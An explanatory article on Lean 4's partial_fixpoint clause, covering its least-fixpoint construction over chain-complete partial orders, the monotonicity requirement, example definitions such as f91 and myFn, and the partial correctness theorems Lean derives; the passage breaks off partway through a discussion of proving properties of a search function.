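# Lean's partial_fixpoint and partial correctness theorems for programs that may not terminate

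## What problem does partial_fixpoint solve?

Lean is a functional programming language and a proof assistant, so one file can hold a program, a statement about the program, and a proof of the statement that Lean checks. Adding the clause `partial_fixpoint` to the end of a recursive function definition lets Lean accept the function without a proof that it stops on every input, and people can still prove things about the function. Lean's older ways of writing recursion either require a termination argument, found by a person or by Lean itself, or let the function run but keep its definition out of proofs.

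### Why Lean restricts recursion

In Lean, a theorem is a term with a type, just as the number `3` is a term of type `Nat`, the natural numbers. A proposition such as `2 + 2 = 4` is also a type, and its terms are its proofs, so `t : p` means that `t` proves `p`. According to *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the tutorial Theorem Proving in Lean 4, the `theorem` command is a version of `def`, the command for ordinary definitions. The kernel, the small trusted program that checks whatever Lean adds to its logic, treats the two alike. An implication `p → q` is the type of functions that turn a proof of `p` into a proof of `q`. The proposition `False` should have no proofs, because the function `False.elim` turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything.

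A careless rule for definitions is therefore a careless rule for proofs. Suppose Lean let any definition call itself:

```lean
theorem anything (p : Prop) : p := anything p
theorem disaster : False := anything False
```

Both lines have the right types. The first amounts to "p holds because p holds", and the second applies it to `False`. Lean rejects the first line, and the *Recursive Definitions* chapter of The Lean Language Reference gives circular proofs like this as a reason for restricting recursion. The chapter adds that an infinite loop in an ordinary program could have the type `Empty`, which has no values, and that a supposed value of `Empty` is enough to prove any theorem.

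Functions into types that do have values can cause trouble too. Bradley (2025), in *Why can't we reason about general recursion?*, asked on Lean's Zulip chat what could go wrong if proofs had access to unrestricted recursive definitions. Kyle Miller answered with a function on Booleans that returns the opposite of its own result. In slightly altered form:

```lean
axiom bad : Bool → Bool
axiom bad_eq (b : Bool) : bad b = !(bad b)

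example : False := by
  have h := bad_eq true
  cases hb : bad true <;> simp [hb] at h
```

The two axioms stand in for a recursive definition that Lean would reject. `bad true` must be either `true` or `false`, but the equation makes it `false` if it is `true` and `true` if it is `false`, so `False` follows.

Accepting an equation that no function satisfies would make Lean's logic inconsistent. But an equation can have a solution even if the program that follows it never terminates. For example, a program that follows `loop x = loop (x + 1)` on the natural numbers runs forever, yet every constant function satisfies the equation. Lean could define `loop` as one of these functions and state the equation as a fact about it without contradiction. `partial_fixpoint` depends on this distinction between programs that don't terminate and equations that have no solution.

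### Structural recursion, well-founded recursion and partial

Lean's core theory has no recursive definitions. Instead, it has recursors, built-in operators that process a value of a type such as `Nat` or `List` piece by piece and always terminate. The elaborator, which translates the user's code into the core theory, must therefore replace recursion with something the kernel accepts.

Structural recursion is the simplest case. Each recursive call must be on a strict part of the argument, such as the tail of a list, and the elaborator then translates the function into a use of the recursor. The test is syntactic, so a countdown function passes if it matches its argument against `n' + 1` and calls itself on `n'`, but fails if it compares the argument with zero and subtracts one, although both versions compute the same list.

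Well-founded recursion handles the second countdown. It requires some measure of the arguments to get smaller at every recursive call, in an order with no infinite descent. Lean tries to find a measure automatically, but the programmer can also name one with `termination_by` and prove the decrease by hand if the automatic proof fails.

Sometimes the termination proof is awkward even though the function always stops. *F91 in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) discusses a well-known hard case, the McCarthy 91 function, which returns `n - 10` if `n` is above 100 and otherwise computes `f91 (f91 (n + 11))`. The natural measure is `101 - n`. The inner call clearly lowers it, but the outer call lowers it only if `f91 (n + 11)` is greater than `n`, which is a fact about the output of a function that Lean has not yet accepted. A programmer can include this fact in the result type, but Breitner warns that the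 technique can be hard or tedious for larger examples.

Other functions cannot be proved to terminate. For example, a search for the least number with a given property runs forever if no number has it.

The keyword `partial` removes the need for a termination proof. Lean still checks that the function type-checks and that its result type is inhabited, meaning that it has at least one value. The second check rules out the loop of type `Empty`. Lean then compiles the function and gives the logic only an opaque constant, which has a name and a type but no usable definition. The manual's example is `nextPrime`, which tries successive numbers until one is prime. It always stops because there are infinitely many primes, but proving this formally would take real work. With `partial`, Lean cannot prove that `nextPrime n` is prime, but it can still prove that two functions which both print `nextPrime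 n` in the same sentence are equal, since that proof doesn't use the definition of `nextPrime`.

### The compiled program and the logical definition

Every recursive function that Lean accepts has two versions, one for the compiler and one for the kernel, though the kernel's version of a `partial` function is little more than a name. The elaborator first produces a version that still contains the recursion, which The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* calls a pre-definition. The compiler receives the pre-definition unchanged. The kernel receives a different term, in which recursors, well-founded recursion or a partial fixpoint replace the recursive calls.

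The split has practical reasons. The compiler can handle functions that the kernel treats as opaque or never receives. Programmers also need predictable performance, and translation into recursors can change how much work a program does, for instance by changing which arguments it evaluates and when. Breitner (2025) states in the conference talk abstract *Recursive Definitions in Lean* that the translation does not affect compiled code at all.

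The defining equation connects the two versions. After building the logical function, Lean proves that it satisfies the equation the programmer wrote, and later proofs use that equation to replace a call with the function's body. All such proofs are about the logical function, not about running time, memory or a process that hangs. In the logic, every function has a value at every argument of the right type, so even if a program never returns on some input, someone has to choose a value for the logical function there.

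### Option, bind and do-notation

For many functions, the chosen value is `none`. A value of type `Option α` is either `none` or `some v`, where `v` has type `α`. The Lean Language Reference's *Optional Values* explains that a function from `α` to `Option β` can represent a partial function, with `none` where the function is undefined. In everyday code, `none` means that a program stopped early without an answer, for example because a list was too short.

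Code that uses several optional values has to check each one. *Functional Programming in Lean*, a textbook, introduces the remedy in Functional Programming in Lean's *One API, Many Applications* with a function that fetches the first and third entries of a list. Written compactly, it is:

```lean
def firstThird (xs : List α) : Option (α × α) := do
  let a ← xs[0]?
  let c ← xs[2]?
  return (a, c)
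```

The expression `xs[2]?` is `some x` if `xs` has a third entry `x`, and `none` otherwise. The function returns `some (10, 30)` for `[10, 20, 30]` and `none` for `[10, 20]`.

The left arrows are shorthand for an operation called bind, written `>>=`. Bind takes an optional value and a function for the next step. If the value is `some x`, bind passes `x` to the function; if it is `none`, bind returns `none` without running the next step. *do-Notation for Monads*, in Functional Programming in Lean, translates `let a ← e` followed by more code into `e >>= fun a => ...`. A type constructor is a monad if it has a bind and an operation `pure` that wraps a plain value, and the two obey a few laws, which *The Monad Type Class* in the same book sets out. `Option` is the simplest monad that matters here; others pass along error messages, logs or a changing state.

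Bind also works as expected if `none` represents a call that never returns. A program waiting for that call never reaches its next step, and bind gives `none` for the whole computation.

### What partial_fixpoint accepts

Breitner's version of the McCarthy function changes the result type to `Option Nat` and adds the clause. In do-notation it looks like this:

```lean
def f91 (n : Nat) : Option Nat := do
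  if n > 100 then
    return n - 10
  else
    let m ← f91 (n + 11)
    f91 m
partial_fixpoint
```

The definition has no measure or termination proof. Lean takes the equation's least defined solution, called its least fixpoint, and proves that the equation holds for it. The compiled program runs as written, and `f91 42` evaluates to `some 91`.

Functions in a suitable monad, such as `f91`, are one of the two kinds that the clause covers. In these the result of a recursive call may feed into further steps, so long as the code passes it on through bind and similar operations and does not match on the `Option` directly. The other kind is a tail-recursive function with an inhabited result type. Tail-recursive means that the function returns the result of any recursive call unchanged. The Lean Language Reference gives a search as an example:

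```lean
def find (p : Nat → Bool) (i : Nat) : Nat :=
  if p i then i else find p (i + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

A function that adds one to the result of its recursive call is not tail-recursive, and Lean rejects it if it returns a plain number.

A proof can establish more about a function that returns an `Option` than about one that returns a plain `Nat`. Suppose `find` searches for a number that satisfies `p` and returns it as a `Nat`. If `p` never holds, the equation for `find` only makes each value equal to the next, so `find` could be 42 or any other number, as the manual notes. Unlike `Nat`, `Option` has a spare value, `none`, that can represent a search that never ends. For `Option`-valued functions, Lean also supplies a theorem, `partial_correctness`, about the calls that return a `some` result.

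In the thread that Bradley started in January 2025, he quoted an older document on the changes from Lean 3 to Lean 4. According to that document, another proof assistant, Isabelle, let users prove properties of partial functions, but there were no plans to build the same for Lean 4. By the time of the thread, Joachim Breitner had built it, and the `partial_fixpoint` clause already worked in Lean's nightly builds. It became generally available in version 4.17.0 on 3 March 2025, and the release notes, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.17.0* (2025), list it among the new language features as change 6355. Version 4.20.0 used the same machinery for recursive definitions of predicates (The Lean Language Reference). Breitner expects `partial_fixpoint` to be most useful in program verification, and gives the example of Aeneas, a package that models Rust programs in Lean with `partial_fixpoint`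 definitions.

Some people will use `partial_fixpoint` on functions that do terminate, just to avoid proving termination. Someone reading a theorem about such a function then cannot tell from the definition whether the function terminates.

### Partial correctness, total correctness and vacuous truth

Let `f` be a function from `Nat` to `Option Nat`, and let `P n r` state that `r` is an acceptable result for the input `n`. Two different claims go by the name of correctness:

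```lean
∀ n r, f n = some r → P n r        -- partial correctness
∀ n, ∃ r, f n = some r ∧ P n r     -- total correctness
```

Partial correctness means that any result the program returns satisfies the specification. Total correctness also requires the program to return a result. After defining `f91`, Breitner proves total correctness by showing that `f91 n` equals `some 91` for `n` up to 100 and `some (n - 10)` above that, where `some` indicates that the call terminates.

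An implication is vacuous, in Lean as elsewhere, if it is true because its premise is never met. A proof of `p → q` is a function from proofs of `p` to proofs of `q`. If `p` has no proofs, the function has no cases to handle, and `False.elim` completes it for any `q`.

In the discussion that Bradley began, Breitner defined `stoppingTime`, which counts how many steps a number takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule: halve an even number, and triple an odd one and add one. The function returns 0 at the input 1, and elsewhere one more than the stopping time of the next number. For 10, it returns `some 6`. Another participant asked about the input 0. Half of 0 is 0, so the equation makes `stoppingTime 0` one more than itself. If it were `some k`, then `k` would equal `k + 1`, which is impossible, so the logical function must have the value `none` at 0. Aaron Liu posted a proof of this, along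 with the result of running the compiled function on 0, which was a stack overflow instead of a returned value.

Lean's kernel will accept a proof of "if `stoppingTime 0` returns `r`, then `r` is 6". It will also accept a proof of "if `stoppingTime 0` returns `r`, then `r` is not 6". The two statements do not conflict, because `stoppingTime 0` never returns. Both have the form of a partial correctness theorem, but neither describes a number that the program computes. This is easy to spot with an input as simple as 0, but it may not be in a larger program whose author chose `partial_fixpoint` to avoid the question of termination.

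## How does Lean turn an equation that may not terminate into a function?

Lean treats the body of a recursive definition as a rule that takes a candidate function and returns a new one, which calls the candidate wherever the body has a recursive call. `partial_fixpoint` starts from the least defined candidate, which returns `none` on every input, applies the rule repeatedly to improve it, and takes the limit as the function's logical definition. Lean must also prove that the limit exists and satisfies the programmer's equation. The proof relies on an order that ranks functions from less to more defined.

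A small function is enough to show each step. Protzenko (2025), in *reasoning about the outcome of `partial_fixpoint`*, asked on Lean's Zulip chat how to prove things about such definitions, and a reply from Aaron Liu contained this one, shown here with its two branches swapped:

```lean
def myFn (a b : Int) : Option Int :=
  if a ≠ 0 then myFn (a - 2) (b + 1)
  else some b
partial_fixpoint
```

The program takes 2 from `a` and adds 1 to `b` until `a` is 0, then returns `b`. If `a` is odd or negative, it never reaches 0 and the program runs forever. This nontermination depends on the arguments being integers. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so `1 - 2` is `0`. A `Nat` version would therefore return `some 3` for the inputs 5 and 0.

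### Ordering values and functions

A partial order is a relation, written `⊑`, with three properties. Every `x` satisfies `x ⊑ x`; if `x ⊑ y` and `y ⊑ z`, then `x ⊑ z`; and if `x ⊑ y` and `y ⊑ x`, then `x = y`. Two elements may be incomparable, meaning neither `x ⊑ y` nor `y ⊑ x` holds. In Lean's *Init.Internal.Order.Basic*, the library file that holds the theory behind `partial_fixpoint`, `x ⊑ y` means `x` approximates `y`.

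On `Option`, `x ⊑ y` holds exactly when `x` is `none` or `x` equals `y`. So `none` is below everything, and `some 3` and `some 4` are incomparable even though 3 is less than 4. The order compares how much is known about a result, which is nothing for `none` and everything for `some a`. Mathematicians call this a flat order.

Lean extends the order to functions by comparing them input by input, so `f ⊑ g` means that `f x ⊑ g x` for every `x`. In that case, `g` returns the same result as `f` wherever `f` returns one, and may also return results on inputs where `f` does not. If `f 0` is `some 3` and `g 0` is `some 4`, neither function is below the other, whatever they return on other inputs.

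A chain is a set in which any two elements are comparable. In `Option`, a chain can contain `none` and at most one `some` value, because two different `some` values are incomparable. The least upper bound of a set is the smallest element that is greater than or equal to every member of the set. For a chain in `Option`, it is the `some` value if the chain has one, and `none` otherwise. For a chain of functions, Lean takes the least upper bound separately at each input. If one function in the chain returns `some 3` at an input, the others return `none` or `some 3` there, so the least upper bound returns `some 3`.

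A chain-complete partial order, or CCPO, is a partial order in which every chain has a least upper bound. Every CCPO has a least element, written `⊥`. The empty set is a chain, and every element is an upper bound of it, so the least upper bound of the empty set is the least element. Lean defines `⊥` as this least upper bound. Among functions into `Option`, `⊥` is the function that returns `none` on every input.

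The definition requires a least upper bound only for chains because other sets may not have one. For example, nothing in `Option` is above both `some 3` and `some 4`. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) presents fixpoint theory for complete lattices, which are orders in which every subset has a least upper bound. Lean's propositions form a complete lattice, and Lean uses this to define predicates recursively, but `Option` requires the version of the theory for chains.

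### The approximations of myFn

Replacing the recursive call in `myFn` by a call to a parameter `f` gives an ordinary definition with no recursion in it:

```lean
def F (f : Int → Int → Option Int) : Int → Int → Option Int :=
  fun a b => if a ≠ 0 then f (a - 2) (b + 1) else some b
```

`F` is the functional of the definition. A function `f` satisfies the programmer's recursive equation exactly if `f = F f`, that is, if `f` is a fixpoint of `F`.

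The search starts with `f₀ = ⊥` and continues with `f₁ = F f₀`, `f₂ = F f₁` and so on. The function `f₁` returns `some b` if `a` is 0. Otherwise it calls `f₀` and gets `none`. The function `f₂` calls `f₁` if `a` is not 0, so `f₂ 2 b` is `f₁ 0 (b + 1)`, which is `some (b + 1)`. After `k` steps, `fₖ` returns a result if `a` is one of 0, 2, 4, ..., 2(k − 1), and the result is `b` plus half of `a`.

| Arguments (a, b) | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | Limit |
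|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | some 0 | some 0 | some 0 | some 0 | some 0 | some 0 |
| 2, 0 | none | none | some 1 | some 1 | some 1 | some 1 | some 1 |
| 4, 0 | none | none | none | some 2 | some 2 | some 2 | some 2 |
| 6, 0 | none | none | none | none | some 3 | some 3 | some 3 |
| 5, 0 | none | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| −2, 0 | none | none | none | none | none | none | none |

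A row changes at most once, from `none` to a result. For the inputs 6 and 0, the change comes at step 4, because the program makes four calls: `myFn 6 0`, `myFn 4 1`, `myFn 2 2` and `myFn 0 3`. For the inputs 5 and 0, the values of `a` are 5, 3, 1, −1 and so on, and no step produces a result.

The step number counts how deeply calls are nested, which may be less than the number of calls. In Breitner's `f91`, `f91 100` calls `f91 111` and then `f91 101`. Both return without further calls, so the three calls need only two steps. By hand calculation, `f91 42` first gets its value `some 91` at step 16.

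The functions `f₀`, `f₁`, `f₂` and so on form a chain, and their least upper bound is the limit in the last column. The limit returns `b` plus half of `a` if `a` is even and not negative, and `none` otherwise. Applying `F` to the limit gives the same function, so the limit satisfies the equation. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) builds the factorial function in the same way, from an increasing sequence of partly defined functions.

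The equation has solutions other than the limit. If `a` is odd, the equation only requires `myFn a b` to equal `myFn (a - 2) (b + 1)`, so a function that returns `some 7` for every odd `a` and agrees with the limit elsewhere is also a solution. A program that follows the equation would never return that 7. Choosing the limit excludes such invented results because it is the least solution, which means that every other solution returns the same results wherever the limit returns one, and may add results elsewhere.

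The equation alone is therefore not enough to prove that `myFn 5 0` is `none`. Rewriting with it turns `myFn 5 0` into `myFn 3 1`, then `myFn 1 2`, and never finishes. A proof must also use the fact that Lean defines `myFn` as the least solution.

### Why monotonicity is enough

The construction works for `myFn` because `F` is monotone, which means that `f ⊑ g` implies `F f ⊑ F g`. A more complete guess can add results to the output of `F` but cannot remove or change any. Since `⊥` is below everything, `f₀ ⊑ f₁`. Applying `F` to both sides gives `f₁ ⊑ f₂`, applying it again gives `f₂ ⊑ f₃`, and so on. Each row of the table therefore changes at most once.

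Monotonicity makes the approximations a chain. To prove that the limit of this chain satisfies the equation, the usual textbook theorem makes the stronger assumption that `F` is continuous. Applying a continuous function to the limit of a chain gives the same result as applying it to each member and then taking the limit. Applying `F` to the limit of `f₀, f₁, f₂, ...` therefore gives the limit of `f₁, f₂, f₃, ...`. The two limits are equal because dropping the first member of an increasing chain does not change its limit. Both *Operational methods in semantics* and *Information, Processes and Games* give this theorem.

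A functional can be monotone without being continuous. Here is one, for functions from `Nat` to `Option Nat`:

- `H f 0` is `some 0` if `f` returns a result at every input from 1 upwards, and `none` otherwise.
- `H f 1` is `some 0`.
- `H f (n + 2)` is `f (n + 1)`.

The iteration starts from `⊥`, and step `k` gives results at the inputs 1 to `k`. No finite step gives results at all inputs from 1 upwards, so none gives a result at 0. The limit of the finite steps has results everywhere except at 0. It isn't a fixpoint, because applying `H` once more adds a result at 0, so the iteration has to continue past the limit. The test in the first line inspects infinitely many calls, so no program could carry it out, but a mathematical definition can contain it.

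In *Recursive Definitions of Monadic Functions*, Krauss (2010) used the continuous version in Isabelle. He wanted to define programs that work on data in memory, such as one that traverses a linked list. A list in memory may loop back to its beginning, so the program may never stop. Isabelle's existing tool could not handle such a function, because whether it stops depends on the contents of memory, which the monad hides from the tool. Passing the memory as an ordinary argument would have made the code messy, and the tool would still have proved the recursive equation only for inputs on which the recursion terminates. Isabelle's code generator needs equations without conditions. A workaround covered some common cases, but people had to define other functions by hand. For one function in a unification algorithm, the definition and its induction rule took about 450 lines of proof.

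Krauss's method first proves that the functional is continuous, then defines the function as the functional's least fixpoint, and finally derives the equation from the fixpoint theorem. A tool can prove continuity automatically because the proof follows the program's structure. He needed five rules, one each for function arguments, bind, expressions without recursive calls, recursive calls and conditionals.

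Near the end of the paper, Krauss described a variant that requires monotonicity instead of continuity, and credited Brian Huffman with pointing it out. The variant uses transfinite iteration, which continues after each limit, so chains may be any totally ordered sets, not just sequences numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. New monads are easier to add because users only have to prove that bind is monotone. Uncountable chains must also have least upper bounds, but this holds automatically in a flat order, where a chain has at most two members. Krauss thought the variant might be preferable and left the details for later work.

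Isabelle's `partial_function` command now works this way. In *HOL/Partial_Function.thy*, Krauss requires a monotone body and never mentions continuity. According to its comments, Lean's file follows the Isabelle development.

### The definition of fix

Transfinite iteration sounds as if it needs infinite numbers to count the steps. Lean avoids them with an inductive definition of the set of all approximations. With some type information left out, it amounts to:

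```lean
inductive iterates (f : α → α) : α → Prop where
  | step : iterates f x → iterates f (f x)
  | sup (hc : chain c) (hi : ∀ x, c x → iterates f x) :
      iterates f (csup hc)
```

Here `f` stands for the functional, and `csup` gives the least upper bound of a chain. The first rule puts `f x` in the set whenever `x` is in it. The second rule puts the least upper bound of a chain in the set whenever all the chain's members are in it. This rule also covers the starting point `⊥`, which is the least upper bound of the empty chain.

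*Theory Complete_Partial_Order*, the Isabelle file on which `partial_function` depends, contains a full proof that a monotone `f` has a least fixpoint. The argument is short enough to follow here:

1. Every iterate `x` satisfies `x ⊑ f x`. If `x ⊑ f x`, monotonicity gives `f x ⊑ f (f x)`, so applying `f` preserves the property. Taking least upper bounds preserves it too. If `s` is the least upper bound of a chain of such elements, each member `x` satisfies `x ⊑ f x ⊑ f s`. So `f s` is an upper bound of the chain, and `s ⊑ f s`.
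2. Any two iterates are comparable. The proof is an induction on both of them. For two iterates of the form `f x` and `f y`, it uses monotonicity and the fact that `x` and `y` are comparable. To compare `f x` with the least upper bound `s` of a chain, it checks whether some member of the chain is above `f x`. If so, `f x ⊑ s`; if not, every member is below `f x`, and therefore `s ⊑ f x`.
3. The set of iterates is therefore a chain, and it has a least upper bound `p`. By the second rule in the definition, `p` is itself an iterate.
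4. Step 1 gives `p ⊑ f p`. Since `p` is an iterate, so is `f p`, and `p` is an upper bound of all iterates, so `f p ⊑ p`. The two together give `p = f p`.

The proof doesn't need `f` to be continuous because it never exchanges `f` with a least upper bound. A similar induction shows that `p` is the least fixpoint. Let `z` be any fixpoint. If an iterate `x` is below `z`, then `f x ⊑ f z = z`, and if all members of a chain are below `z`, so is their least upper bound. Therefore every iterate, including `p`, is below `z`.

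In Lean, `fix f hf` is the least upper bound of the iterates, where `hf` is a proof that `f` is monotone, and the theorem `fix_eq` states that it is a fixpoint. For `myFn`:

```lean
open Lean.Order

example (hF : monotone F) : fix F hF = F (fix F hF) :=
  fix_eq hF
```

According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean applies this to a definition marked `partial_fixpoint` by first finding a CCPO for the function's type. For `myFn`, the CCPO comes from the flat order on `Option` and the input-by-input order on functions. Lean then replaces the recursive calls with a parameter to get `F`, and runs an automatic procedure to prove that `F` is monotone. It defines the logical `myFn` as `fix F` with this proof, and later proofs use the equation given by `fix_eq`.

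Lean marks `fix` as noncomputable because its definition relies on the existence of a least upper bound without giving a way to calculate it. This matters only for proofs, since the compiled program doesn't use `fix`. For a structurally recursive function, Lean can often check a claim such as `f 3 = 8` by computing both sides. But `myFn 6 0` doesn't unfold by computation, so a proof that it equals `some 3` has to rewrite with the equation four times.

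### How Lean proves monotonicity

The programmer supplies no termination proof, but Lean still needs a proof that the functional is monotone. A tactic, which is a program that constructs proofs, produces it. The tactic works through the function's body from the outside in and applies a lemma for each construct.

Breitner's `f91` is a good test because one recursive call receives the result of another. Its functional returns `some (n - 10)` if `n` is above 100, and otherwise computes `f (n + 11) >>= fun m => f m`. The tactic first fixes the argument `n`, since Lean compares functions input by input, and then splits the `if`. The first branch doesn't mention `f`, so it is constant in `f` and therefore monotone. The second branch is a bind, which is monotone if both of its parts are. The parts are `f (n + 11)` and, for each `m`, `f m`. Both are monotone because they apply `f` to an argument,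 and a larger `f` gives a larger value at every argument. This completes the monotonicity proof, which, unlike a termination proof for `f91`, uses no facts about the numbers that the function returns.

The main lemma shows that bind preserves monotonicity. If `f ⊑ g`, then `(B f >>= C f) ⊑ (B g >>= C g)`, where `B` and `C` are the two parts of a program and are both monotone. Krauss's Isabelle proof changes one part at a time. It first replaces `B f` with `B g`. If `B f` is `none`, the whole bind was `none`, and anything is above `none`. Otherwise `B f` equals `B g`, so the bind is unchanged. The proof then replaces `C f` with `C g`. If `B g` is `none`, both binds are `none`. If `B g` is `some y`, the comparison reduces to `C f y ⊑ C g y`, which holds because `C` is monotone.

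Lean records this property in a type class called `MonoBind`. A monad belongs to the class if each of its types has a partial order and its bind is monotone in both arguments. `Option` belongs to it, and so do several monads that add error messages, settings or a changing state to an existing monad.

Tail-recursive functions don't need a bind. Each branch of the body returns either a fixed value or `f` at some argument, so the body is monotone in `f` under any order on the results. Lean can therefore use a flat order with an arbitrary value of the result type at the bottom. Krauss noticed this in 2010 and described tail recursion as the special case with no monad. The condition of an `if`, the value that a `match` inspects and the arguments of other functions are not tail positions, because the result of a recursive call there can be used without being returned directly.

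Real programs also make recursive calls inside loops and list operations. The manual's example is a tree in which each node has a list of subtrees, and a function that reverses the order of the subtrees at every level:

```lean
structure Tree where
  cs : List Tree

def Tree.rev (t : Tree) : Option Tree := do
  return Tree.mk (← t.cs.reverse.mapM (Tree.rev ·))
partial_fixpoint
```

`mapM` runs a monadic function on each element of a list and collects the results. In `Option`, it returns `none` if any of these calls does. `Tree.rev` passes itself to `mapM`, which makes the recursive calls. Krauss's prototype could not handle this, and he listed a rule for `mapM` as future work. Lean has a lemma that `mapM` is monotone in the function it receives, and the tactic applies this lemma.

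Lean has similar lemmas for many other operations on lists and arrays, including `filterM`, `foldlM`, `foldrM`, `anyM`, `allM` and `findM?`. Another covers `forIn`, the operation behind `for` loops in do-notation, so the manual can also write the tree function as a loop that builds the new list one subtree at a time. Programmers can add support for their own operations by proving a monotonicity lemma for each one and tagging it with the attribute `partial_fixpoint_monotone`. Isabelle has a corresponding collection of lemmas called `partial_function_mono`.

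Adding lemmas cannot make the logic inconsistent. The attribute goes on a theorem, and `fix` takes the finished monotonicity proof as an argument, and the kernel checks that proof like any other. A mistake in the tactic could make Lean reject a valid definition, but the kernel would still reject an invalid one.

### Definitions that Lean refuses

The tactic can fail on functions that are perfectly well behaved. The following version of `List.findIndex` looks for the position of the first element that satisfies `p`:

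```lean
def List.findIndex (items : List α) (p : α → Bool) : Option Nat :=
  match items with
  | [] => none
  | first :: rest =>
    if p first then some 0
    else match List.findIndex rest p with
      | none => none
      | some r => some (r + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

Lean rejects it with the message that it could not prove `List.findIndex` to be monotone in its recursive calls. The outer `match` causes no problem because it matches on the list. The inner one matches on the result of a recursive call, and the tactic has no lemma for that. Each recursive call is on the tail of the list, so Lean would accept the function by structural recursion without the clause on the last line. When the clause is present, Lean tries no other method.

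One change makes the definition acceptable. The manual replaces the inner `match` by

```lean
    else (· + 1) <$> List.findIndex rest p
```

where `<$>` is the map operation, which applies a function to the value inside a `some` and leaves `none` alone. The two versions compute the same thing. The inner `match` sends `none` to `none` and `some r` to `some (r + 1)`, so it is monotone, and so is the whole functional. Lean refuses the first version because its tactic cannot find the proof.

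The manual also shows a version that returns a plain integer, with −1 for "not found". It stores the result of the recursive call as `r` and returns `r + 1` unless `r` is −1. Lean rejects this version too, with an error message saying that a `MonoBind` instance may be missing. This time the functional may actually be non-monotone. For instance, if 0 is the least element of the flat order on integers, then `0 ⊑ 5`, but adding one to each side gives 1 and 6, which are incomparable.

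A `match` on a recursive result can do much worse than these examples. Consider a definition that swaps the two cases:

```lean
def g (x : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  match g x with
  | none => some 0
  | some _ => none
partial_fixpoint
```

If `g x` is `none`, the equation makes it `some 0`. If it is `some` of anything, the equation makes it `none`. No function satisfies this, just as no function on Booleans returns the opposite of its own result. Lean refuses the definition, but stating the equation as an axiom shows what would follow from accepting it:

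```lean
axiom g : Nat → Option Nat
axiom g_eq (x : Nat) :
  g x = (match g x with | none => some 0 | some _ => none)

example : False := by
  have h := g_eq 0
  cases hg : g 0 <;> simp [hg] at h
```

At any input, the approximations alternate forever between `none` and `some 0`, starting from `none`, so they don't form a chain and there is no limit to take. The functional isn't monotone either, because `none ⊑ some 5`, but it maps `none` to `some 0` and `some 5` to `none`, and `some 0` is not below `none`.

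The inner `match` in `List.findIndex` has the same form as the one in `g`, so a checker that looks only at the form must accept both or reject both, and accepting both would let a user prove `False`. Lean could in principle examine the branches and try to prove that a particular `match` is monotone, but the existing tactic doesn't, and rewriting the code with `<$>` or do-notation is usually easy.

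Protecting the logic from contradiction is only part of the reason for requiring monotonicity. Suppose the equation is

```lean
k x = match k x with
  | none => some 0
  | some r => some r
```

The equation has many solutions, such as the function that always returns `some n`, for any number `n`, so adding it to Lean would cause no contradiction. But it has no least solution, because `some 0`, `some 1` and the rest are incomparable and `none` doesn't satisfy the equation. A program that followed the equation would call itself forever, yet in every solution the result is a number. If Lean picked one of these solutions, a `some` value in the logic would no longer mean that the program returns anything.

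The line `none => some 0` causes the problem. If `none` stands for a call that never returns, this line requires the program to return 0 after waiting forever, which no program can do. A monotone functional can't do this either, because if it produces a result from `none`, it must produce the same result from every `some` value. Bind, map and the loop operations all meet this requirement, so users don't have to check it case by case for programs built from them.

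### Adding one to a result that never arrives

*Mutually Recursive Partial Functions* (Thiemann, 2025) gives `f x = 1 + f x` as an example of an equation that Isabelle's command must exclude. The equation has no solution on `Nat` because no natural number is one more than itself. Lean rejects the definition because the recursive call isn't in tail position.

Changing the result type to `Option Nat` makes the same recursion acceptable:

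```lean
def f (x : Nat) : Option Nat := do
  let r ← f x
  return r + 1
partial_fixpoint
```

As with `stoppingTime 0`, only `none` satisfies the equation, so the equation is enough to prove that `f x` is `none` for every `x`. This differs from `myFn 5 0`, where the equation is not enough to prove that the result is `none`. The iteration starts at `⊥`, which is already the solution because applying the functional to `⊥` gives `⊥`.

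In both versions, the program needs its own result before it can return one. Every value of `Nat` is a number, and no number satisfies the equation. `Option Nat` also contains `none`, which monotone operations pass along unchanged, so at least one function always satisfies the equation.

### Mutual recursion

Two functions that call each other give two equations with two unknowns, which Lean solves together. The functional takes a pair of candidate functions and returns a pair, and one pair is below another if each component is below the corresponding one. The iteration starts with two functions that return `none` everywhere. The product of two CCPOs is also a CCPO, and the tactic has lemmas for forming a pair and for taking either component, so the rest of the construction stays the same.

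The Lean Language Reference requires every function in a mutually recursive group to have the `partial_fixpoint` clause. Functions can form such a group without a `mutual` block, because Lean lifts helper functions written under `where` or `let rec` out of the main function. If a helper and the main function call each other, both need the clause.

Isabelle's `partial_function` command accepts only one function at a time, so Thiemann wrote a wrapper that merges several functions into one. The merged function takes an argument with a tag that identifies which original function to run, and it tags its result in the same way. The wrapper recovers each original function by tagging the input and removing the tag from the output. The result's tag has to go inside the monad, so that the merged function returns an optional tagged value. A tagged choice between several optional values would not be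 a monadic type, and `partial_function` would reject it. The wrapper proves all the original equations, and Thiemann reports using it to simplify parsers that read proofs in XML format. It does not derive an induction rule for the separate functions from the merged function's rule.

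## What theorems does Lean supply about the function?

For every function defined with `partial_fixpoint`, Lean proves the equation the programmer wrote and supplies an induction theorem called `fixpoint_induct`. If the function returns an `Option`, Lean also derives `partial_correctness`, a theorem for proving that every returned result has a given property. Every solution satisfies the equation, but the induction theorems rely on how Lean built the least solution, so they can prove facts that don't follow from the equation alone.

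### The unfolding equation

For `myFn`, the equation is:

```lean
example (a b : Int) :
    myFn a b = if a ≠ 0 then myFn (a - 2) (b + 1) else some b := by
  rw [myFn]
```

The tactic `rw [myFn]` replaces the call on the left with the function's body, which makes both sides of the equation identical. The equation holds for all integers `a` and `b`, including those on which the program runs forever.

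The Lean Language Reference describes the equation as holding propositionally, which means that a proof has to cite the equation each time it unfolds a call. For a structurally recursive function, the equation holds definitionally, so Lean accepts either side in place of the other without a proof.

If the program stops, enough rewriting reaches the result. Dorais (2025), in *Using `partial_fixpoint`*, asked on Zulip how to prove this for `find`, a search that takes the starting number as its first argument and returns a plain `Nat`. He wanted to show that if some `j ≥ i` satisfies `p`, then `find i p` also satisfies `p`. Lean rejected his first attempt, a recursive proof with `partial_fixpoint` at the end. Kyle Miller explained that `partial_fixpoint` needs a result type with at least one value, and a theorem's type has a value only once somebody has proved the theorem.

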